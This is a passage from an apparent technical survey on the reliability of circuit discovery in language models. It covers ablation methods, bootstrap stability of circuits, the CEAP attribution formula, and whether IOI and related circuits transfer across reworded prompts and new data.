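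Researchers face the same choice with IOI. Zero ablation suits someone who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model predict a name. Mean ablation suits someone who takes that for granted and wants to know only how the model picks which name. The two methods can give different scores that are both correct, because they measure different things. But if a score changes when the average covers four prompts instead of a hundred, the difference is measurement error.

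Recent results also depend on the ablation method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found docstring circuits by replacing ablated activations with values from corrupted prompts, then tested the circuits using average values instead. Accuracy was 0.00 for circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but 0.92 for one in Llama-3.2-1B. The paper suggests that sensitivity to the method grows with the share of edges ablated. If so, the smallest circuits, which are usually the easiest to understand, would depend most on the method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reran its main experiments with averages instead of zeros because zero is an arbitrary value for a component's output.

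Some of this sensitivity comes from ablating heads one at a time. In IOI, the Backup Name Movers take over when the main heads fail, so removing one backup from an intact model has little effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify these backups by ranking heads. Ranking them by the effect of removing each one alone gave an AUC (the chance that a backup ranks above another head) of 0.60 when the ablation used zeros and 0.75 when it used averages. The sample of prompts mattered far less, since repeating the test with four random seeds changed the AUC by only about 0.01 to 0.02. The paper's own method, which accounts for what else has been ablated, gave AUCs between 0.94 and 0.97 across all four kinds of replacement tested, so the choice of ablation made little difference.

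### Drawing the prompts again

Miller and colleagues tested circuits that already existed. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search itself. All three had worked on the study that counted explanations of tiny XOR networks. In the new paper they describe circuit discovery in the language of statistics. On a single prompt, an edge's importance is

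S(e) = metric with edge e patched − metric on the clean run

An edge's true importance for the task would be the average of S(e) over every prompt that counts as an example of the task. Researchers have only a sample of these prompts, so they average over the sample and then apply a rule, such as keeping the edges with the largest scores. Errors in the averages carry over into the circuit, and the rule can magnify them, because a slightly lower score can remove an edge completely.

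When every edge in GPT-2 small was patched exactly, one prompt at a time, for IOI and Greater-Than, the standard deviation of an edge's importance score across prompts was often about half its average. With EAP's gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. EAP therefore adds a good deal of noise to effects that already vary across prompts.

An edge's average score can be reliable even when its score varies between prompts, if there are enough prompts. Suppose the scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Over 100 prompts, the standard error of the average is 1/√100 = 0.1, so if the cutoff for the circuit is 0.95, the edge will fall below it in about 31% of samples. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.01 and the edge will almost never fall below the cutoff. This problem mainly affects edges near the cutoff, and a circuit search may have many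 of them.

Méloux and colleagues then ran EAP-IG repeatedly on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the version of that Llama model trained to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement (SVA). They varied the data in three ways. In the bootstrap, they made 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from one dataset, with the same prompt allowed to appear more than once. They also generated new datasets of the same kind, and they paraphrased the prompts, except for SVA, whose prompts were too simple. These are the average Jaccard overlaps between the resulting circuits:

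| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SVA, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| SVA, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| SVA, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
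| Average | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The averages are not quite comparable, because the paraphrase column has no SVA results. On the five combinations that appear in all three columns, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

It is strange that circuits vary most under the bootstrap, since it uses no new prompts. For a simple average, redrawing n prompts from a dataset of n produces about as much spread as collecting n new ones, which is why statisticians use the bootstrap. New datasets of the same size should therefore give circuits that vary about as much. The gap can't be due to a bootstrap dataset repeating some prompts and containing only about 63% of the originals.

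In Méloux and colleagues' tests of IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. Redrawing the same prompts should not make circuits so much worse, so the two experiments probably differed in something else, such as dataset or circuit size. If the bootstrap started with fewer prompts, its circuits would overlap less for that reason alone. The general mechanism may be somewhat robust to changes in the prompts, as Méloux and colleagues infer from the higher overlaps, but the table can't show that rewording a prompt changes a circuit less than redrawing the sample does.

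They also conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models, because the bootstrap overlap for IOI was 0.67 in GPT-2 small and below 0.4 in both Llama models. Training Llama to follow instructions made little consistent difference. But GPT-2 and Llama differ in design as well as size, and the bootstrap circuits in GPT-2 matched their model much better, giving a different answer on only 11% of IOI prompts. With new datasets, the overlap for IOI was almost the same in GPT-2 (0.88) and the base Llama model (0.86).

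A search can also return much the same poor circuit every time, so a high overlap doesn't mean that the circuits are good. The SVA circuits in the Llama models overlapped by 0.66 to 0.80 but disagreed with the full model on about three-quarters of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Of the eight combinations in the table, only SVA in GPT-2 small passes. Even that result should be treated with caution, because the paper reports a KL divergence of zero between the circuit and the model, although their answers differ on 8% of prompts.

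### Changing the search settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and ran seven versions of the search on Llama Instruct, changing how it estimated each edge's effect, how it combined scores across prompts and what it inserted in place of a signal. They compared each result with the most typical of the seven circuits. For IOI, one version returned nine edges, while the typical circuit had six. The two circuits shared only one of their 14 distinct edges, an overlap of 0.07.

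None of the seven IOI circuits did the task, so their lack of overlap doesn't tell us whether the methods would agree on circuits that work. The circuits contained between 3 and 12 edges, and each disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The Greater-Than results are more informative. Two circuits, one with 28 edges and the other with 10, had similar errors (19% and 20%) but shared only three edges. They may have made their mistakes on different prompts, though.

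Méloux and colleagues got more favourable results in a larger experiment on Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, where they varied the data and the settings together and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so all 330 circuits left out the same 98% or more of the edges. The circuits were much less consistent in which of the 464 they included. About half of these edges appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, 94 in at least 30%, and only seven in more than 70%. The most frequent edge, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%.

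The circuits may therefore have a stable core of edges, while the other edges vary. Jaccard overlap can't reveal such a core, but Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted measure might. *CIRCUS* (2026) provides some support for a core. It compared circuits from 25 combinations of settings and found that only 2.5% of edges appeared in all 25. On average, these edges had about 70 times the influence of edges that appeared in just one circuit. However, an edge's stability was only weakly related to the effect of ablating it (a rank correlation of 0.29), so the most stable edges aren't necessarily the most important.

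In a further experiment, Méloux and colleagues corrupted the prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, and varied its strength from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the strength, and their overlaps were most erratic at around 0.2. Changing the strength also changes what the experiment tests. The edges that respond to a slight disturbance under weak noise are not necessarily the ones that matter when strong noise makes the input almost unreadable.

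### A steadier score for each edge

If the estimates are noisy, a better formula might give more repeatable circuits without any extra data. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for one by examining EAP-IG. If the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K equal steps, and aₖ and gₖ are the edge's signal and gradient at step k, the score is

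integrated gradients = (a_K − a₀) / K · (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{K−1})

This formula assumes that the signal moves equally far in every step. In a real network, a signal may barely change for most of the path and then jump. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each gradient by the distance the signal actually moved in that step:

conductance = g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1})

An example adapted from their proof shows the difference. Suppose there are three steps, in which signal A moves by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, and the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. The largest movement has no effect on the output because the gradient at that step is 0, so A's real effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is also the value conductance gives. Integrated gradients multiplies the total movement of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9. Signal B moves by 1 in each step with a constant gradient of 1/3,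 so its effect is 1 and both formulas give 1. Integrated gradients therefore ranks A above B, although patching B would change the output more.

Wu and colleagues proved that whenever the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance ranks the branches in the same order as patching them would, and that integrated gradients doesn't always do so. Their method, CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching), is EAP-IG with conductance in place of integrated gradients, and it requires about the same amount of computation.

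To test whether CEAP gives more repeatable circuits than EAP-IG, researchers drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, ran each method on every set, and averaged the circuit overlap across the six pairs of sets. They tested IOI, SVA and Greater-Than in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. They treated each prompt template separately because they had found that different templates use different circuits. Overall, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. Both methods used 200 steps, so the gain doesn't come from CEAP taking more steps.

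However, CEAP did not consistently produce more faithful circuits. Wu and colleagues point out that both formulas follow the signals through the intact model. A faithfulness test freezes the excluded edges at their corrupted values, so the remaining signals take a different path from the one used to score them. Scoring each edge more accurately can make the selection more repeatable without fixing this mismatch.

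### Extreme scores on single prompts

Miller and colleagues concluded that the IOI circuit does the task faithfully on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. They also concluded that some of the circuit's apparent success comes from very high and very low scores cancelling out in the average.

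Wu and colleagues think the extreme scores are mostly harmless. They measure unfaithfulness, the distance of a faithfulness score from 1:

unfaithfulness = |circuit's response − model's response| / |model's response|

The response is how far the metric moves when the corrupted prompt changes to the clean one. Unfaithfulness is the gap between the model's response and the circuit's, divided by the model's response, so the same gap produces a larger unfaithfulness when the model's response is smaller. If the model's response is 0.50 and the circuit's is 0.45, the gap is 0.05 and the unfaithfulness is 0.1. If the model's response is 0.001 and the circuit's is 0.051, the gap is still 0.05, but the unfaithfulness is 50.

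The most striking case was an SVA prompt in GPT-2 small. With 31 edges, its circuit had an unfaithfulness of 0.267. As Wu and colleagues added edges, its unfaithfulness rose to about 80, even though a larger circuit should be closer to the full model. They had searched for a circuit on this prompt alone, so averaging over other prompts couldn't be the cause. A circuit can match the model on one prompt because its errors happen to cancel, and adding a correct edge can then worsen the match.

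If dividing by a tiny response causes the extreme scores, they should occur on prompts where the model responds weakly, and the gaps on those prompts should be small before division. Wu and colleagues found both patterns across most templates of the three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Greater-Than was a partial exception, because its gaps tended to grow with the response at first and then shrink.

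The divisor explains only part of a small circuit's poor relative score on weak prompts. When the model responds more strongly to a prompt, most of the increase comes from its most important edges, while the many minor edges contribute about as much as before. The minor edges therefore account for a larger share of the response on a weak prompt, and a small circuit leaves them out. Even if the missing amount is small, it might change the answer when the model is nearly undecided.

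This analysis supports Wang and colleagues' choice to average before dividing, which gives little weight to prompts with tiny responses. But it doesn't explain every bad result on a single prompt. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, De Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used KL divergence, which has no such divisor, to find the prompts on which published circuits differed most from the full model. The IOI and docstring circuits still failed to behave like the model on some ordinary prompts from their own tasks. Variation between prompts can also reveal a real difference in mechanism. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes an SAE feature that seemed important for IOI in general but was involved only when the repeated name came first.

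### Which part of the instability researchers can remove

Sampling error is the easiest source of variation to reduce, because it shrinks as researchers add prompts. Researchers can also discard edges whose scores are too uncertain. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) does this by recalculating each edge's score on bootstrap datasets and keeping the edge only if a confidence interval lies clearly on one side of a threshold. But its formula divides the spread of the bootstrap scores by the square root of the number of bootstrap datasets. Running more bootstrap datasets can therefore make the interval arbitrarily narrow without adding any prompts, so the interval understates the uncertainty from a small sample.

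*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a stronger safeguard. It runs any search method on many random subsets of the data and makes no decision about components whose place in the circuit is too uncertain. For the rest, it proves that changing the dataset by up to a stated amount would not change the decision. The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and worked better on unfamiliar data. The guarantee covers only these limited changes, and a search method with a consistent bias could still lead to a certificate for the wrong component.

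Better formulas and experiments remove some of the remaining error, as CEAP and conditional ablation did. But more data won't make a test that uses zeros agree with one that uses averages when the two define the task differently, so researchers can only state which one they used and why. More data does give a more precise estimate of an edge's average importance, but it won't remove the variation that Méloux and colleagues found with exact patching, because the edge will still matter more on some prompts than on others.

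Méloux and colleagues also distinguish the instability they measured from non-identifiability, which would persist even with unlimited data. Bootstrap overlaps can't be used to separate the two. Chen and colleagues found nearly disjoint IOI circuits in GPT-2 using searches constrained to avoid each other's edges, and a larger sample of prompts would probably not have made those searches produce the same circuit.

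## Changed prompts: whether a circuit survives new wording

More prompts from the same templates make the estimate of a circuit more precise, but they can't show whether the circuit works on sentences the templates never produce. To find out, researchers have to change the wording but keep the task the same. They can then test the old circuit on the new prompts or search for a new circuit on them, and the two approaches can give very different impressions of whether the circuit survives.

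### When both names are repeated

The published algorithm for IOI outputs the name that isn't repeated. Nainani and colleagues wrote prompts on which it should fail. In the double version, they added "Mary was happy" between Mary and John's trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names occur twice. In the triple version they also added "Mary sat on a bench", so that the right answer is now the most repeated name. They ran GPT-2 small and the published circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. These are the average logit differences and the ratio between them, which is their measure of faithfulness:

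| Prompts | Full model | Published circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Double | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Triple | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model does worse on the new prompts but still favors the right name, with a logit difference of 2.12, which makes "Mary" about eight times as likely as "John". The circuit does much better than the model, and on the triple prompts it does as well as on the base prompts. The circuit is therefore a poor account of the model, whose performance clearly drops because of something that doesn't affect the circuit.

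Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the faithfulness test itself, and called the effect S2 Hacking, after the second mention of the subject (the second "John"). The published circuit ties each path to a particular token, and the test replaces the signals on all other paths with averages. On a double prompt, this has the following effect:

1. In the full model, the Duplicate Token heads detect two repetitions, one at the second "Mary" and one at the second "John".
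2. The circuit has no path from the second "Mary" to these heads, because base prompts contain no second "Mary". The test therefore replaces that signal with an average.
3. The only repetition signal left concerns "John". It passes through the Induction heads to the S-Inhibition heads.
4. The S-Inhibition heads lower the Name Movers' attention to "John", so the Name Movers copy "Mary".

In effect, the researchers' ablation singles out which repeated name the circuit should suppress. The attention patterns fit this explanation. In the full model, S-Inhibition head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8) attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the circuit, it attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary". Two other S-Inhibition heads attend mostly to "John" even in the full model, which helps explain why the model usually gets the answer right.

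To see how the model handles these prompts, Nainani and colleagues restored the missing paths and repeated the original patching experiments. The circuit for double prompts has the same 26 heads and 110 edges as the original, plus 10 new edges that carry information from the second "Mary". The circuit for triple prompts adds another 10 edges for the third "Mary". Both circuits therefore have 100% head overlap with the original, and their edge overlap is 92% and 85%, respectively. Their faithfulness is 0.77 and 0.78. The edge overlap was bound to be high because the search started from the old circuit and added to it. The head overlap is stronger evidence, since the patching experiments covered every head in the model and found no important new Name Movers or S-Inhibition heads.

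With the new wording, each head still does roughly the job that Wang and colleagues assigned to it, but their algorithm can't explain the answer, because "remove the repeated name" doesn't single out a name when both are repeated. The model must choose between them some other way. Nainani and colleagues found a partial candidate in head 2.2, a Previous Token head that attends mainly to whichever name came first. Both the model and the new circuit do better when the correct name comes first.

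### The worst prompts from the same templates

Even without new templates, a circuit can fail on some prompts without the average score showing it. To find such prompts, de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired each of 1,000 IOI prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts and ran the published circuit on all million pairs. The KL divergence between circuit and model averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. In the worst case, the prompt describes Tiffany and Sean going to the house and Sean giving away a basketball. The model's most likely next word is "Tiffany", while the circuit's is "them".

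Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic contexts may activate parts of the model outside the circuit. But in all ten pairs, the right answer is a woman's name and the corrupted prompt mentions only men, and five of the pairs use the same corrupted prompt. The inserted signals may therefore explain the failures as well as the romantic contexts do. The evidence for this is clearer in the docstring circuit, where seven of the ten worst pairs use the same corrupted prompt, which has a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit's top prediction is "file", which doesn't occur in the prompt it is meant to complete.

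The test was deliberately harsh, since the corrupted prompt could mention a different place and object from the original. When both prompts used the same place and object, as in earlier work, the average divergence for IOI fell to 0.59. Some pairs were still extreme, with the worst about 15 standard deviations above the average. The Greater-Than circuit did much better than the other two. Even in its ten worst cases under the harsh test, its top prediction matched the model's.

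Worst-case testing doesn't need enormous samples. De Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that the 96th percentile of about 1,300 random samples has a 95% probability of being an upper limit for 95% of all cases. Reporting the 96th percentile beside the average would take little extra work.

### 136 pairs of variants

IOI in GPT-2 small is a single case, so Rai and colleagues repeated the transfer test on a much larger scale. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, remembering which object is in which box, and completing a repeated sequence of names. The variants changed the complexity (three people instead of two), the syntax (passive instead of active) or the kind of label ("Person X" instead of a name). The researchers found a separate circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, keeping the top 5% of edges.

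A transfer from variant i to variant j fails if the circuit from i does clearly worse on j than j's own circuit:

faithfulness of circuit j on j − faithfulness of circuit i on j > noise floor

Rai and colleagues estimated the noise floor by redrawing the test prompts 2,000 times and measuring how much a circuit's score varied. It was typically about 0.06. They compared only variants that differed along one dimension, which gave 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B:

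| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The most striking failure came from changing only the position of the right answer. Each prompt listed eight objects in eight boxes and then asked about one box. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first box scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, even though the list and sentence pattern were the same. Transfer and edge overlap both declined as the positions got further apart. Edge overlap was between 0.60 and 0.76 for neighbouring positions, but 0.41 for the first and last.

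If a circuit transfers in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other. In Llama, for example, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but the reverse was not true. Rai and colleagues therefore treat only the seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction as strong evidence of different mechanisms.

The totals mostly describe the box task, which provides 101 of the 136 pairs. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transferred both ways, 16 one way and 4 neither way. A circuit may also count as failing when it scores 0.80 and the dedicated one scores 0.90. The noise floor covers variation from the choice of test prompts, but not from searching on a different sample. Some of the smaller shortfalls might therefore also appear between two circuits for the same variant, though none of these caveats explains a fall from 0.93 to 0.27.

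The variants also may not all be the same task. In the passive version of IOI, John "was given" a drink, and the model has to name the person who gave it. The answer is still the name that occurs once, but in the original version that person receives the drink.

### One faithful circuit, two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues explain these failures by arguing that a task can have several mechanisms, which the usual search merges. The search did the same with the separate circuits for addition and boxes, merging them into one that was faithful to both.

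That circuit worked because the search had combined the two single-task circuits, not because it had found a third, more general one. In Llama, 28% of the combined circuit's edges were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. The mixture of prompts didn't have to be even. In GPT-2, the sequence-completion circuit scored −0.47 on IOI. When IOI prompts made up 30% of the data, the resulting circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as a dedicated circuit, and at 40% it was equally faithful. With plain EAP, two of nine mixtures did not produce a circuit that worked on both tasks. In one of them, the mixed circuit worked on addition but scored only 0.08 on boxes.

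Rai and colleagues propose to sort the prompts before searching:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, list the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total score.
3. Reduce these lists to 20 numbers each and use a standard clustering method to group the prompts with similar lists.
4. Run the ordinary search on each group.

Sorting prompts into groups worked well when the data contained different tasks. A GPT-2 dataset of IOI and sequence-completion prompts split into seven groups, none of which mixed the two tasks. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in both directions, sorting also put most prompts from the two variants into different groups. In four of those pairs, each group's circuit clearly worked on one variant and not on the other, while random grouping produced a visible boundary for two. For the remaining pairs, sorting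 was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of groups within a task themselves, because the automatic method made too many. They describe the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, and these results don't support a much stronger claim.

### Circuits for single prompts

Grouping still averages over prompts within each group. Wu and colleagues avoided this by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups of templates. Circuits within a group had a lot in common, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits depended on the template in all their tests of GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which also covered IOI and Greater-Than. The IOI result for GPT-2 is less reliable because even circuits with 6,000 edges fell short of the target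 faithfulness.

One cause may be that the agreement templates pose different problems. In "The teachers the parent", the last word determines the form of the next verb, so the information is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the determining word is near the start, so attention heads have to move the information to the last position. If the two groups differ in this way, it is less surprising that their circuits overlap so little.

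Wu and colleagues took one prompt of each kind and swapped their circuits, which had an overlap of 0.13. On the prompt about the teachers, the full model favoured the correct verb form by 0.12 in probability, and the prompt's own circuit favoured it by 0.07. The circuit from the senators prompt favoured the wrong form by 0.22. They conclude that the transferred circuit pushed the answer toward the wrong form. But a circuit that did nothing might produce the same result, because all excluded edges carry signals from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form. Without the model's score on that prompt, we cannot tell whether the circuit reversed the answer or simply failed to transfer.

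Wu and colleagues also tested whether weight sparsity could solve the problem, using the models in which Gao and colleagues had set nearly all weights to zero. A model with so few connections might have to use one circuit for all templates. The tasks were to close a string with the right quotation mark and to distinguish "else" from "elif" in Python code. In a dense and a sparse model that predicted code about equally well, the average overlap between templates on the first task was 0.37 for the dense model and 0.31 for the sparse one. On the second task it was 0.39 for both. Among the sparse models, removing more weights raised the overlap from 0.31 to 0.34 on the first task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the second, but it also raised the overlap between the two tasks. The sparser models may be using each part for more purposes without merging the circuits for different templates into one.

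Template dependence may have more to do with the model learning several ways to solve a problem than with interference between features in superposition. If templates had different circuits mainly because features share neurons, the difference should shrink in models trained to spread features over fewer neurons, but it did not shrink in the matched pair of models.

### The same head with different inputs

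An edge shows that one component reads from another, but not what it reads. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, looked inside the edges. They began with the score that decides how strongly a head attends from one token to another:

score = σ₁(x·u₁)(v₁·y) + σ₂(x·u₂)(v₂·y) + …

Here x and y are the residual-stream vectors at the two tokens. The directions u and v and the strengths σ come from the head's weights. Each term is a separate channel that contributes a lot only if both x and y have large components along that channel's directions. Since x and y are sums of earlier components' outputs, the score divides into many small contributions, each from one component through one channel. ACC++ removes the most influential contributions until the head no longer attends to the token, and records these as the signals that caused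 the attention. It then repeats the process for the heads that sent those signals. This requires one run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

Franco and colleagues applied the method to IOI prompts with 15 different wordings, each in two name orders. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clean clusters according to whether the correct name came first or second, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, however, the circuits formed smaller, more numerous clusters that corresponded to the wording.

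Head 9.9, one of the original Name Movers, was part of the circuit in both GPT-2 clusters but received very different signals in each, which a comparison of heads alone would not show. When the right name came second, as in a sentence about Jack and Kelly in which Jack gives away a basketball, four earlier heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 9.9 used this signal to copy the name. When the right name came first, this signal was absent, and the head relied on more general signals about repetition and sentence structure.

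These descriptions are suggestive at best, since a language model wrote them and another judged them. In Franco and colleagues' test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that worked better than chance, compared with 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ also explains only why heads attend where they do. When a signal comes from an MLP block, the method doesn't trace what caused the block to produce it.

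Name order had also mattered in the results of Miller and colleagues and of Nainani and colleagues. Results from several methods therefore indicate that "the IOI circuit" in GPT-2 small is an average of two cases, one for each name order.

Translation is a larger change than rewording. Franco and colleagues tested mGPT, a multilingual model, on IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model reused many components across languages, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. The circuits still clustered first by sentence template and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with correlations above 0.8. These correlations rest on only six pairs of languages.

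Franco, Tassis and colleagues have softened their main conclusion. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that "there is no single circuit for IOI in any model" and proposed describing "prompt families" instead, each with one representative circuit. In the revised paper, they keep the representative circuits but claim only that different prompt formats go with distinctly different circuits. This weaker claim fits the evidence better, because two clusters of circuits can share many signals, as those in GPT-2 do.

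### Does a stable circuit predict good performance?

If a model uses one method for a whole task, it may also handle unfamiliar cases better. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, turned this idea into a measure. It doesn't choose a set of edges at all. Every edge e keeps its score:

c(e) = average loss with e ablated − average loss of the intact model

To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks all the edges by their scores on each and calculates the correlation between the rankings. A model's circuit stability on a task is the average correlation over pairs of subtasks. If the task can be divided into subtasks in several ways, its stability is the lowest of the resulting averages.

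Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight, and tested Gemma-2 2B. At a correlation of 0.6, the subtasks formed about five families. Sums with a longer first number fell into a different family from sums with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect the answer. Swapping the two lengths also changed accuracy, in some cases by more than 20%. Accuracy declined smoothly within a family as the numbers grew, but could drop sharply between families.

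A second experiment tested phi-1.5 on true-or-false expressions. Adding brackets to an expression whose only operator is "not" never changes its value, but it changed the model's circuit and reduced accuracy by 40%. Brackets can change the value of an expression that contains "and". The circuits differed here too, but accuracy fell much less. Sun concludes that stability is good only where the task calls for a single method.

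That conclusion is reasonable, but it makes the measure a weaker predictor, because a low correlation can be either a warning or a sign of understanding, and the researcher has to know the task well enough to tell which. The ranking also gives equal weight to every edge, including the many thousands that hardly affect the answer. In a third experiment, asking two larger models to reason step by step improved both their accuracy and their stability on questions about sports. But Sun split those questions at random, and acknowledges that this measures variation between samples, not between subtasks. Overall, the study shows that differences between circuits can go together with differences in accuracy, but not that a circuit measured on one set of prompts can predict accuracy on another.

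### Why the overlaps disagree

The studies report anything from identical circuits to almost disjoint ones. Much of the disagreement comes from what they compared:

| Study | Prompts behind each circuit | Parts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Many, from one IOI variant | Heads | 1.00 |
| Nainani and colleagues | Many, from one IOI variant | Edges | 0.85 to 0.92 |
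| Rai and colleagues | 600, from one variant | Edges (top 5%) | 0.41 to 0.76 for box positions |
| Wu and colleagues | One | Edges | Almost 0 between two template groups |

Pooling prompts can hide differences between them. Suppose the circuits for two templates have 100 edges each and share 20, so their overlap is 20 / 180 = 0.11. If two datasets each contain both templates in equal parts, circuit searches on the two datasets will tend to return the same mixture of edges, and the overlap will be close to 1. This may partly explain why Méloux and colleagues found fairly high overlaps after paraphrasing, since each of their circuits also averaged over many prompts.

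Circuits from different prompts overlap more when measured by shared heads than by shared edges, because the same heads can be connected differently on different prompts. The overlap is lower still when an edge counts as shared only if it carries the same signal. Franco and colleagues used this stricter measure, so they distinguish circuits that Nainani and colleagues would treat as identical. The two results are compatible. GPT-2 small seems to use largely the same heads for all these IOI prompts, with extra connections when both names are repeated and different signals when the names change places.

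The overlap between two circuits is also a weak guide to whether they transfer to each other's prompts. In Rai and colleagues' study, the median edge overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all. No threshold on overlap could have predicted which circuits would work on new prompts. And since Chen and colleagues found nearly disjoint circuits for the same IOI prompts, a low overlap between two templates doesn't prove that the model processes them differently. A failed transfer is better evidence of a difference, especially if it fails in both directions, and tracing a difference in what a head reads is better evidence than either.

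### Smaller claims, or none about tasks

Rai and colleagues and Franco and colleagues propose narrower claims. They would describe one circuit for each group of prompts that the model processes similarly, and define the groups by the model's own computation. This is practical if there are few groups, and some results suggest that there can be. Fifteen wordings of IOI fell into two clusters in GPT-2 small, and sequence-completion circuits transferred between all the variants tested.

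Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. If so, someone who edits a circuit to change a model's behaviour can't rely on the edit to work when a user rewords the request. They also consider it a defect that the models use separate circuits where one would do.

Their practical warning seems right, but their general conclusion goes further than their evidence. A task can have unlimited templates without needing a new circuit for each one. Rai and colleagues' mixtures show that one circuit can be faithful to two very different kinds of prompt if the search includes both. A circuit that covers a whole task may therefore exist and even be easy to find, but it would be a collection of mechanisms rather than one algorithm.

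Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. By that definition, a circuit can never fail on its own task, because any prompt on which it fails belongs to another task. The definition is useful only if researchers can tell in advance which prompts belong together. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to do this yet, and Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign a new prompt to one of their groups. For now, a researcher with a circuit for each known group still has to test every new template to find out which circuit applies, if any.

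## Changed data: whether a circuit survives new inputs

The task and sentence pattern can also stay the same while the words change, either to rarer ones than in the original prompts or to words from another source. In the most thorough test of such a change, circuits mostly kept working on the new words, even though the search returned a different-looking circuit each time. Two older studies, neither about circuits, gave reason to expect worse results.

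### Two early warnings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied what single neurons represent in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, by looking at the ten sentences that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Any one of these lists alone would have seemed convincing evidence of what the neuron represents. Across four collections of text, the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns.

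The annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons and 82% of the lists for random directions in the activation space, but in only 14% of the lists of random sentences. A clear pattern is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a neuron for anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster furthest along a direction differs between collections. A few directions did keep their meaning. For 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common within one collection as the neuron's activity rose. This held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, though that is still far more than expected by chance.

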